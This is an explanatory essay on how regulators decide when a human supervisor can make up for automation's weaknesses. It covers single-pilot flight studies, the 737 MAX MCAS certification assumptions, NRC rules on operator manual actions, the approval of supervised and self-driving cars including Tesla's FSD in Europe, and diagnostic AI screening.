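- **Noticing incapacitation.** In an older experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a co-pilot, who sees sweating or odd behaviour and can ask about it. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would then discover a collapse seven or eight minutes late on average, and cargo flights carry no attendants.
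- **Taking over.** People think poorly just after waking, for up to 35 minutes according to earlier research. Most participants in one experiment had difficulty keeping to a fixed recovery period before the woken pilot joined in. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeper must wake, understand and put on a mask in that time.
- **Checking decisions.** One pilot who was alone during a simulated medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.

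The pilot who stays awake has problems too. Four-fifths of the crews in the fatigue experiment reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilot must also stay strapped in for the whole 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits.

Some results favoured the manufacturers. In the fatigue experiment, lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But the experiment was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit, though for less than three minutes, when the fire began.

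EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that the flights would be unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would monitor the lone pilot and help the sleeping pilot catch up after waking, so those systems could not be counted toward safety. EASA placed the burden of proof on the party that wanted to remove the supervisor. That seems right when the existing arrangement has a long safety record and the replacement has none.

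EASA would need further research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). That September, AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reported that the finding had effectively halted regulatory progress. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, went further in a paper for ICAO's Assembly, arguing that automation cannot compensate for an absent second pilot without compromising safety. Its members have jobs at stake, though its factual case largely follows EASA's study.

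### Showing an equivalent level of safety

The US rule on compensating factors, section 21.21, is a general form of the test that the reduced-crew proposal failed. The manufacturer has to make the case for equivalent safety, and the FAA has to accept it.

The FAA records such a finding in a memorandum. It identifies the provision, describes the part of the design that does not literally comply, lists the design changes, equipment or operating limits that compensate, and explains why these give equivalent safety. Suppose a provision calls for coloured markings on a dial, and the manufacturer wants a digital display with no dial. The manufacturer might use numbers that change colour near a limit, add an alert, and show that pilots notice a dangerous reading at least as reliably as they would with the markings. The compensation must provide the protection that the missed provision was meant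 to give, so a stronger wing would not make up for a display that pilots read less reliably.

This is a compensatory rule inside a conjunctive one. The manufacturer may meet a provision by other means, but cannot make up for failing it by exceeding another. The regulation does not specify how much evidence is needed to show equivalence when the compensating factor is a person. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, have written conditions for crediting an operator's action in place of a fire barrier.

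A manufacturer can also rely on pilots without asking for a finding of equivalence, because the ordinary methods for showing compliance let it assume that pilots will respond. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in reshaped housings. In some conditions, the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. When a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading from that sensor could activate it.

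Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after they released the switches. To end the cycle, they had to cut electric power to the stabilizer with two other switches and turn it by hand.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that, when Boeing assessed this hazard, it expected pilots to recognise an unwanted movement readily, immediately counter the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. These assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Based on them, Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload, and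 its probability had to be remote.

The rating then determined how reliable the equipment had to be. Certification practice commonly allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. A function with a major rating could therefore depend on one sensor. If Boeing had assumed that crews would sometimes fail to respond and the aircraft would then crash, the function would have needed a higher rating and some protection against a faulty sensor.

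The arithmetic behind the 1% rule shows how large this assumption is. If false activations happened as often as a major rating allows, and each would destroy the aircraft unless the crew intervened, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 activations for crashes to stay at one per billion hours. Under the 1% rule, a second pilot was assumed to fail once in 100 times, and that figure had an experiment as its starting point. Real sensors may fail less often than the rating permits, but the calculation still needs a failure rate for the crew. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no available method for estimating the likelihood of human error with a particular design.

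Boeing tested pilots in an engineering simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this. The pilots felt the heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, without the other warnings that a false angle reading would produce. Boeing repeated the assessment in 2016 after extending MCAS to lower speeds, and kept the rating.

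### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first fatal crash, a Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight, a warning that the aircraft is close to a stall. The airspeed and altitude readings also differed between the two sides. After MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, the captain cut off power to the stabilizer. He restored it, the problem came back almost at once, and he cut it off again. The crew finished the flight trimming by hand.

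The next day, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 got the same warnings on take-off from Jakarta. They asked a controller for their altitude and speed. After they retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. All 189 people on board died.

Nine days later the FAA ordered an expanded flight manual procedure that described the symptoms and told pilots to cut off the power and leave it off, so the aircraft still relied on its crew for protection against a bad sensor.

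On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to a reading 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the cut-off switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. By then the stabilizer was holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. Two short electric adjustments about half a minute before impact suggest that the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

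The first Lion Air crew survived by cutting off the power, but it responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian crew took the main step in the procedure and still lost the aircraft. One can argue that the procedure worked for the first crew and that better training would have saved the others, and the NTSB accepts that training and experience affect how pilots respond. Three flights are too few to estimate a catch rate, but they are enough to show that one failure in 10,000 was a very optimistic figure. In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews' reactions in the two accidents had differed from what Boeing and the FAA expected.

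### Changes after the crashes

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that Boeing and other airliner makers reassess any case in which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking account of every alert that could accompany the fault. It also recommended that the FAA develop tested methods for checking such assumptions and write them into its rules, and it called for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. The board saw a precedent in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew find the cause.

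The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It moves the stabilizer only once for each high-angle event, whereas before it could do so repeatedly. It also cannot move the stabilizer so far that pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the column alone. Pilots also needed new training, but the software changes do more because they make a false activation rarer and leave the crew able to fly the aircraft if one occurs.

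Congress addressed the assumptions in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA often delegates parts of certification to a manufacturer's own employees. Under the Act, the FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment for an airliner's critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

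## Nuclear plants: an operator's action in place of a fire barrier

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, asks for evidence before a plant may rely on its workers in a similar way during a fire. If the plant lacks the fire protection the rules require, a worker may have to leave the control room during the fire and operate a valve or switch by hand.

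### The rule and its options

A reactor needs cooling even after the chain reaction has stopped, so plants have duplicate sets of shutdown equipment, called trains. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables belonging to duplicate trains, and investigators found that the cables had not been far enough apart. The NRC responded in 1980 with Appendix R to part 50 of its regulations. Section III.G.2 covers places where duplicate trains share a fire area outside the reactor's containment. The plant must keep one train free of fire damage by one of these means:

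- a barrier between the trains that can withstand fire for three hours;
- more than 20 feet of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and an automatic suppression system, such as sprinklers;
- a one-hour barrier around one train, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

The section applies to plants licensed before 1979, and most newer plants have similar terms in their licences. The NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005), a later proposal to amend the section, explains that a three-hour barrier is enough on its own because a fire is highly unlikely to burn for longer than that without anyone intervening. Distance or a one-hour barrier only delays the fire's spread, so something else has to put the fire out. The rule therefore lets one kind of protection make up for another, but only in combinations that the NRC worked out in advance, and none includes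 an action by a worker.

A plant that was unable to comply could either provide a separate means of shutdown under section III.G.3 or ask the NRC for an exemption. The NRC granted many exemptions, including some that relied on workers' actions.

### Thermo-Lag

During the 1980s many plants built their fire barriers by fitting a material called Thermo-Lag around cable trays and conduits. In the early 1990s problems emerged with how the material had been tested, and the barriers turned out not to last the required one or three hours. The NRC told plants to upgrade or replace the barriers, or to comply in some other way.

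When the NRC began systematic inspections in 2000, its inspectors found that many plants had done neither. Some relied instead on operator manual actions, the NRC's term for steps that workers take outside the control room to shut the reactor down safely and keep it shut down. A worker might pull a fuse so that a damaged circuit cannot open a relief valve, or turn a handwheel to reopen a valve that the fire has closed. Some plants had adopted such actions permanently without asking for approval.

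The NRC's *Regulatory Expectations with Appendix R Paragraph III.G.2 Operator Manual Actions* (2006) records how plants defended their use of manual actions. Some argued that a neighbouring section allowed them, and others that III.G.2 did not expressly forbid them. The second argument is weak, because the section requires "one of the following means" and then lists them. But the NRC had approved manual actions case by case for years, and it accepted that plants had misunderstood its past practice. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, said in 2002 that the practice was widespread and had been common before the problems with Thermo-Lag.

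### The 2005 proposal and its withdrawal

In March 2005, facing the possibility of many exemption requests, the NRC proposed adding manual actions to III.G.2 as a fourth option. A plant would assess its own actions against published criteria, and inspectors would check the assessment afterwards. The area where the fire might occur would also need detectors and automatic suppression. The NRC reasoned that people are not reliable enough to replace a three-hour barrier by themselves, and that suppression could slow the fire and give the worker more time.

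Nearly everyone who commented on the proposed rule objected to it. The industry said that automatic suppression would be expensive and add little safety, and that extra water systems could increase the risk of flooding. It also opposed having to show that operators would have time to spare for each action. A draft guide suggested doing this by doubling the time measured in a trial. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on the Proposed Operator Manual Actions Rule*, one company expected to need 20 exemptions per reactor even under the new rule. Public interest groups wanted the existing rule kept as it was.

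The NRC withdrew the proposal in March 2006, saying the change would not achieve its purpose of reducing exemption requests. In *Withdraw Proposed Rulemaking*, the staff's recommendation to the commissioners, Reyes (2006) conceded that only a limited number of plants might be able to meet the new requirements in full, but still held that automatic suppression was essential. The NRC had been willing to accept a worker's action in place of a fire barrier, but many of the plants that wanted this option did not meet the condition of having automatic suppression.

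Plants that had relied on unapproved actions then had to choose among three courses:

- They could comply with the existing rule, by restoring a barrier or providing a separate means of shutdown.
- They could adopt a different fire standard, NFPA 805, which assesses the risk at each plant. By the end of 2005, 37 plants had said they intended to.
- They could request an exemption for a particular action, which would not carry over to another plant or situation.

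The NRC's withdrawal notice, *Fire Protection Program* (2006), gave plants six months to begin corrections and generally three years to finish them, with a separate schedule for plants moving to NFPA 805. In the meantime, a manual action could serve as a temporary measure if it met the inspectors' criteria.

### Feasible and reliable

In 2007, after the proposal ended, the NRC included the criteria in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a guide for staff reviewing exemption requests. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high rate of success. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

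An operator's action must satisfy each criterion that applies to it. Meeting the criteria does not by itself entitle a plant to an exemption, because reviewers also consider detection, suppression and the rest of the plant's fire protection.

The plant compares the time available with the time workers need. The time available runs from the first sign that the action is needed until harm occurs. The time needed includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, fetching equipment, walking to the place, doing the job and checking that it worked. If the fire could cause the problem at any moment, the plant must assume the moment that leaves the least time. It must also allow for delays from conditions that a trial cannot reproduce, such as smoke, a stiff handwheel or a slower crew.

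The suggestion to double the measured time came from six experts the NRC convened in 2004, after a search for usable data found none. They considered a crew that took nine minutes in a trial to detect a fire and pull the right fuses. Their first estimates of the extra time needed in a real fire ranged from one minute to 30. After discussion, five settled on 9 to 12 minutes and the sixth on 18. In a second case, the crew acted only after a valve had opened, and four of the six experts gave figures that implied nearly tripling the measured time. The experts had to hurry that exercise and never revised their figures, but those estimates are still a reason not to treat doubling as cautious in every case. The final guide drops the fixed factor. A plant may instead add time for each likely delay or show that its calculations already contain enough slack.

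**Indications.** Instruments must show workers that the action is needed and, if they cannot see the result directly, whether it succeeded. Some changes are easy to miss. For example, a valve can close without an alarm, changing only which light is lit. In such cases, the NRC suggests posting someone to watch the equipment or adding a reminder to the procedure. Workers also need a second source of information where a fire could make the first one wrong.

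Workers must be able to reach the equipment and get out again despite heat, smoke, radiation, darkness or water on the floor. If smoke could significantly affect visibility, the plant should generally not rely on the action. The equipment must also remain usable, because an electrical fault can jam a motorised valve so badly that nobody can turn it by hand. Keys, ladders and breathing apparatus must be kept in a fixed place, and workers must be able to communicate by radio while wearing masks in a noisy area.

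**Staffing.** Every shift needs enough qualified people for the actions a fire could require. The plant may not count the same person as both a firefighter and the valve's operator during the same fire.

Written instructions must tell workers when to act and what to do, including what to do if the fire damages the equipment before they finish. Workers practise the job in the protective gear they would wear.

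In a timed demonstration, an established crew chosen at random carries out the action under conditions as realistic as safety allows. The plant may not pick its most recently trained crew or lay out the tools beforehand. Complex actions need repeat demonstrations. If the crew cannot finish in time, the plant must change the action or protect the equipment in another way.

One successful demonstration is weak evidence that crews are reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that they fail less than 1% of the time would take about 300 demonstrations without a failure. The NRC never obtains a measured failure rate, and relies on spare time and the other criteria to make up for the limited evidence. It also admits that its pass-or-fail method may be unable to determine whether an action is reliable when time is short and the task is complicated.

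*Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation under these criteria, is 98 pages long. Its attachments include sketches of the fire areas and photographs of the equipment that workers would operate.

### A worked example

The times in this example are invented. A fire closes a valve that supplies cooling water, and a worker must reopen it by hand within 40 minutes. The table gives the times from two demonstrations, one before and one after the plant made some changes.

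| Step | First demonstration (minutes) | After changes (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the closed valve and decide what to do | 6 | 6 |
| Call and brief a worker | 4 | 2 |
| Collect a key and breathing apparatus | 5 | 1 |
| Walk to the valve | 4 | 4 |
| Open it by hand | 4 | 4 |
| Confirm that water is flowing | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 18 |

The first demonstration shows that the action is feasible, with 16 minutes to spare. If the plant doubles the total to allow for a real fire, the new total is 48 minutes and the action fails. The plant could instead add up likely delays: five minutes for a stiff handwheel, four for a detour around smoke and four for a slower crew. That gives 37 minutes, and the action passes. But if the worker might also start from the far side of the plant, five minutes further away, the total is 42 minutes and the action fails. Without a fixed factor, the result depends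 on how complete the list of delays is, and the plant has an incentive to leave delays out.

Changing the staffing and storage is safer than arguing about the list. If the plant assigns a worker to this job on every shift and permanently stores the gear on the way to the valve, the demonstration takes 18 minutes. Doubling that gives 36 minutes, which fits within the time available.

### The worker as a component

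Under these criteria, an operator's action must qualify before a plant may rely on it, just as a fire barrier must. The plant has to specify the job, supply what the job requires and test the result. Naming a competent person and promising that they will respond is not enough. The action must also meet every criterion, so spare time does not make up for a missing instrument.

The agency in the food-aid example could examine its caseworker's checks in the same way. Suppose she has 30 minutes for each file and needs only ten. She is well trained, has no other duties and reads every decision before it goes out. But her screen shows the AI system's summary of a claimant's payslips, not the payslips themselves. If the system misreads a payslip, the summary will contain the wrong income and a correct calculation based on it. Checking the arithmetic will not reveal the error, however much time she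 has.

As with the outdated wage record, she and the system rely on the same faulty source, so she catches none of these errors. The agency would miss this if its demonstration used only planted arithmetic mistakes, because she could catch 100% of those.

The NRC's criterion on indications covers the equivalent problem in a reactor. One faulty pressure signal can feed both the pressure display and another reading calculated from it, and the NRC warns that together these false readings "may appear normal". Its remedy is to use a different instrument or send a worker to look. Comparing a reviewer to a fire barrier is misleading here, because a wall resists fire whether or not anyone knows about the fire, while a reviewer can act only on the information she receives. Her sources of information therefore have to qualify too.

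For the caseworker, that means seeing the original payslips and being able to call the employer when a payslip is unclear. The agency must then time her again. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, she has only five minutes to spare in a 30-minute slot, and the agency will have to give her fewer files or hire another caseworker.

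## Cars: driver supervision and self-driving approval

Two cars may run similar software that steers, brakes and turns at junctions without help, yet need different approvals depending on whether someone has to watch the road. If someone does, regulators treat the software as assistance and count on the driver to correct its mistakes. The driver may have a second or two to do so, whereas a nuclear worker reopening a valve has minutes. If nobody has to watch the road, the car must manage without correction.

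The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2, software steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. At levels 3 to 5, the software does all the driving. A level 3 system still needs a person who will take over when asked. A level 4 system needs no one as long as it stays within set limits, such as one city, and a level 5 system has no such limits. The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the software, so a level 2 system may handle harder streets than a level 3 system built for motorway traffic jams.

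### Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) sets international rules for level 2 systems. Traffic rules differ so much between countries that software may not be able to follow all of them, but under the regulation the driver's continued involvement is "deemed to compensate for this".

The 2024 text, which UNECE has since amended, separates what a system "shall" do from what it "shall aim to" do. A car must have automatic emergency braking, and the driver must be able to override the system at any time. But the system only has to aim to avoid collisions and to detect the limits of the conditions it was designed for. If it cannot detect one of those limits, the manufacturer must explain to the approving authority why that is safe.

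The car must also watch the driver's eyes and hands. At speeds above 10 km/h, the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away and never responds are:

| Seconds since looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tell the driver to look at the road | 140 m |
| 8 | Repeat the warning more strongly, with sound or vibration | 220 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control | 360 m |
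| 18 | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 500 m |

The regulation lets a driver look away for almost five seconds without any warning, though a manufacturer may warn sooner. According to the regulation, current monitors also cannot directly detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Monitoring therefore shows that a driver is in place to supervise, but not how often that driver catches the system's mistakes.

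The regulation also warns that a better system may lead drivers to supervise it less. This could cancel the improvement. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 km and the driver catches 99.9% of these errors, leaving one crash per million kilometres. If an update leads the software to make a tenth as many dangerous errors, but the driver relaxes and catches only 98% of them, there are two crashes per million kilometres. Laboratory studies of inattention give some reason to expect drivers to relax.

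### Tesla's approval in Europe

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. Despite the name, it is a driver assistance system. RDW says that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and that they remain responsible.

According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's application covered more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. Article 39 applies to new technology that does not fit existing rules. Like the FAA's rule on compensating factors, it requires at least an equivalent level of safety.

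According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads over 18 months. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared test vehicles that had it with recent Teslas that did not. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and reviewed the company's statistics. By about mid-June, nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

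The comparison group is sensible, because both sets of cars meet the same European safety rules. But people driving test vehicles may be more watchful than owners who have used the system every day for a year. A record without deaths over 24 million kilometres would also be weak evidence that the system is safer, because ordinary driving over that distance would produce only about 0.12 deaths at five per billion kilometres, roughly the Dutch rate. RDW reports how far equipped cars drove, but not how much of that distance the software drove.

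RDW's safety claim depends on driver monitoring. In April it said that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in a later explanation it called the system "at least as safe". *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), asked for evidence that the monitoring works, including how hands-off driving affects reaction times and whether the car detects a driver holding a phone. RDW's explanation gives no figures for either.

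Tesla's own safety statistics were also disputed. Independent researchers told Reuters that the figures Tesla had given RDW amounted to misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and pointed to its own tests. The Dutch minister refused to reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). Outsiders can hardly check who is right, because Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed (Popa, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, 2026). The same article reports that a US congressman wanted to know whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. RDW says that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable.

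EU member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report of 4 December, says that nearly a dozen countries besides the Netherlands have already given national approval, and that France will vote in favour. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*).

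Pressure from France, Germany and others led Tesla to tighten its driver monitoring and rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla also lowered the maximum speed a driver can set from 50% above the speed limit to 10% above it. Under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, drivers cannot set any default offset above the limit. Reuters reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals, but RDW had said its own approval would remain valid in the Netherlands.

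### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the experimental software failed. The NTSB's 2019 report found serious failings in the software, the operator's conduct and Uber's management.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised an emergency but delayed braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency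 braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one some months earlier. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

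Uber had treated the operator as the safeguard for unfinished software while weakening the other safeguards around her. Only she received a criminal penalty, three years' probation after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had found no basis for charging the company.

### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because the controls on Autopilot, its older level 2 system, might not do enough to prevent misuse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had been investigating Autopilot since 2021. Tesla's remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks when a driver switched on the steering function, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

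NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Those crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten or more. NHTSA concluded that the checks on the driver were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

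The same month, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and its own early tests had raised concerns. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crashes show that some drivers missed hazards they had ample time to see. They can't be used to calculate what share of the system's errors drivers catch, because nobody recorded the errors that drivers corrected in time.

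Newer systems with cameras may do better, but the problem remains. ETSC's letter cites an NTSB finding from March 2026 that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal US crashes.

### Approval without a supervisor

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A manufacturer therefore cannot meet this test by relying on a driver or someone in a control room to make up for weak software.

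Under the Act, a car drives "safely" if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it drives with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Ministers must set out safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or on their phones. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

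The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the system must perform the complete driving task, follow traffic rules, and be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must support this with a safety case, a documented argument based on simulations, track tests and road trials, and keep monitoring the cars after approval. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, records that the drafts relied more on these methods than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules set the required abilities, but an authority must judge whether the evidence for them is sufficient.

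Sources give different dates for when the rules take effect. Connected Automated Driving expected them to enter into force about a month after its July article, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. This may partly be because the forum adopted two instruments, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, which follow different procedures. UN Regulations usually take at least six months to take effect, so January is the more plausible date for the UN Regulation.

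The table compares what the two kinds of approval require of the car.

| Situation | Supervised driving | Self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Assist a driver who keeps watching | Perform the whole driving task |
| Traffic rules | Be designed to follow them when the software starts a manoeuvre; the driver covers the gaps | Follow them without a driver's correction |
| Edge of its scope | Aim to detect it and tell the driver | Detect it and respond safely |
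| Fault in the system | Detect it, warn the driver and withdraw help in a controlled way | Stay in control until a person takes over or the car has stopped |
| Nobody takes over | Bring the car to a safe stop | Bring the car to a safe stop |

Both kinds of approval require the safe stop. An approver cannot accept a supervisor as a substitute, because the car needs the safe stop when the supervisor has failed to respond. Under the UK Act, a car that asks its user to take over must give the user enough time to do so, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with a user who does not respond.

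Stopping safely is also harder than braking, because the car has to assess its situation correctly. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over would have been the right response to many other collisions.

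### Remote staff

Driverless taxis still have human support. At Waymo, the largest US operator, staff respond to requests for help that a car sends when its software is uncertain how to proceed, but the software continues to drive the car. This form of oversight, called escalation, suits a blocked road, where the car can wait for an answer. It would have been little use in the Tempe crash, where the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

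Escalation can also fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops, but some asked remote staff for confirmation first. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars added to the congestion. An approver who relies on remote staff needs to know how the staff would handle a city-wide problem, because the average number of calls per car would not have predicted this backlog.

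Under the UK Act, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems on journeys with nobody in charge inside the car. This remote oversight is in addition to the self-driving test, which the car must still pass without anyone ready to intervene immediately.

### Evidence from the road

The best published evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where Waymo's cars drove. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injury or death.

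The last figure rests on a handful of Waymo crashes. At the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over that distance, so the study could not show much about deaths. It also compared Waymo with actual drivers, including drunk and careless ones, rather than with the careful and competent drivers of the UK Act. With an 85% reduction, Waymo could still be as safe as careful and competent drivers even if they are much safer than the average driver, but the figure does not show how much safer they are.

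There is no public evidence of similar quality for supervised driving. RDW's data have a good comparison group but far less exposure, and the full analysis is not public. ETSC cites 2024 research by US insurers' safety institutes that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. That research did not cover Tesla's present European system, but it does mean that RDW cannot assume a benefit just because the software helps with the driving.

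### The case for keeping supervised driving

Without driver assistance, a Tesla owner in rural France would have to do all the driving, since driverless taxis are not available there. Human drivers cause most of the roughly 20,000 road deaths in the EU each year, and they get tired and look at their phones in ordinary cars too. A system that keeps the car in its lane, detects when a tired driver's eyes close and eventually stops the car could save that driver's life, even if it could never pass the self-driving test. Banning such systems would also remove one route to driverless cars, since Waymo tested with people at the wheel for years before removing them.

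Supporters can add that stricter supervision can backfire, because drivers who are prompted too often to pay attention may switch the system off or try to trick the monitor. Some rules may also add too little safety to justify the inconvenience. For example, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel may not help much if they can do so while thinking about something else.

This is a good argument against demanding full self-driving ability from every assistance system, but a weaker one for any particular system, because new European cars must already have emergency braking and help with staying in lane. As ETSC points out, the relevant benefit is what supervised driving adds to these features. RDW says that the system improves safety when drivers use it correctly, but the crash rate also has to include drivers who use it incorrectly.

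RDW may be able to find out, because it now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. Deaths would be too rare to settle the question soon. At the pace of the first months, the Dutch cars would cover around 130 million kilometres a year, a distance over which ordinary driving leads to fewer than one death. Injury crashes are much more common, but to use them RDW would need to compare owners' cars with similar Teslas on similar roads, separate the kilometres the software drove from the rest, and count crashes that happened just after a driver took over.

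## Diagnostic software with and without a doctor's reading

Medical regulators also ask for different evidence depending on whether a person checks the software's results. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result that no clinician has to confirm. It was the first diagnostic AI the agency allowed to work this way. Most other diagnostic software assists a doctor who also looks at the image.

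### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. With IDx-DR, a primary care clinic can do the screening. A staff member photographs both eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist.

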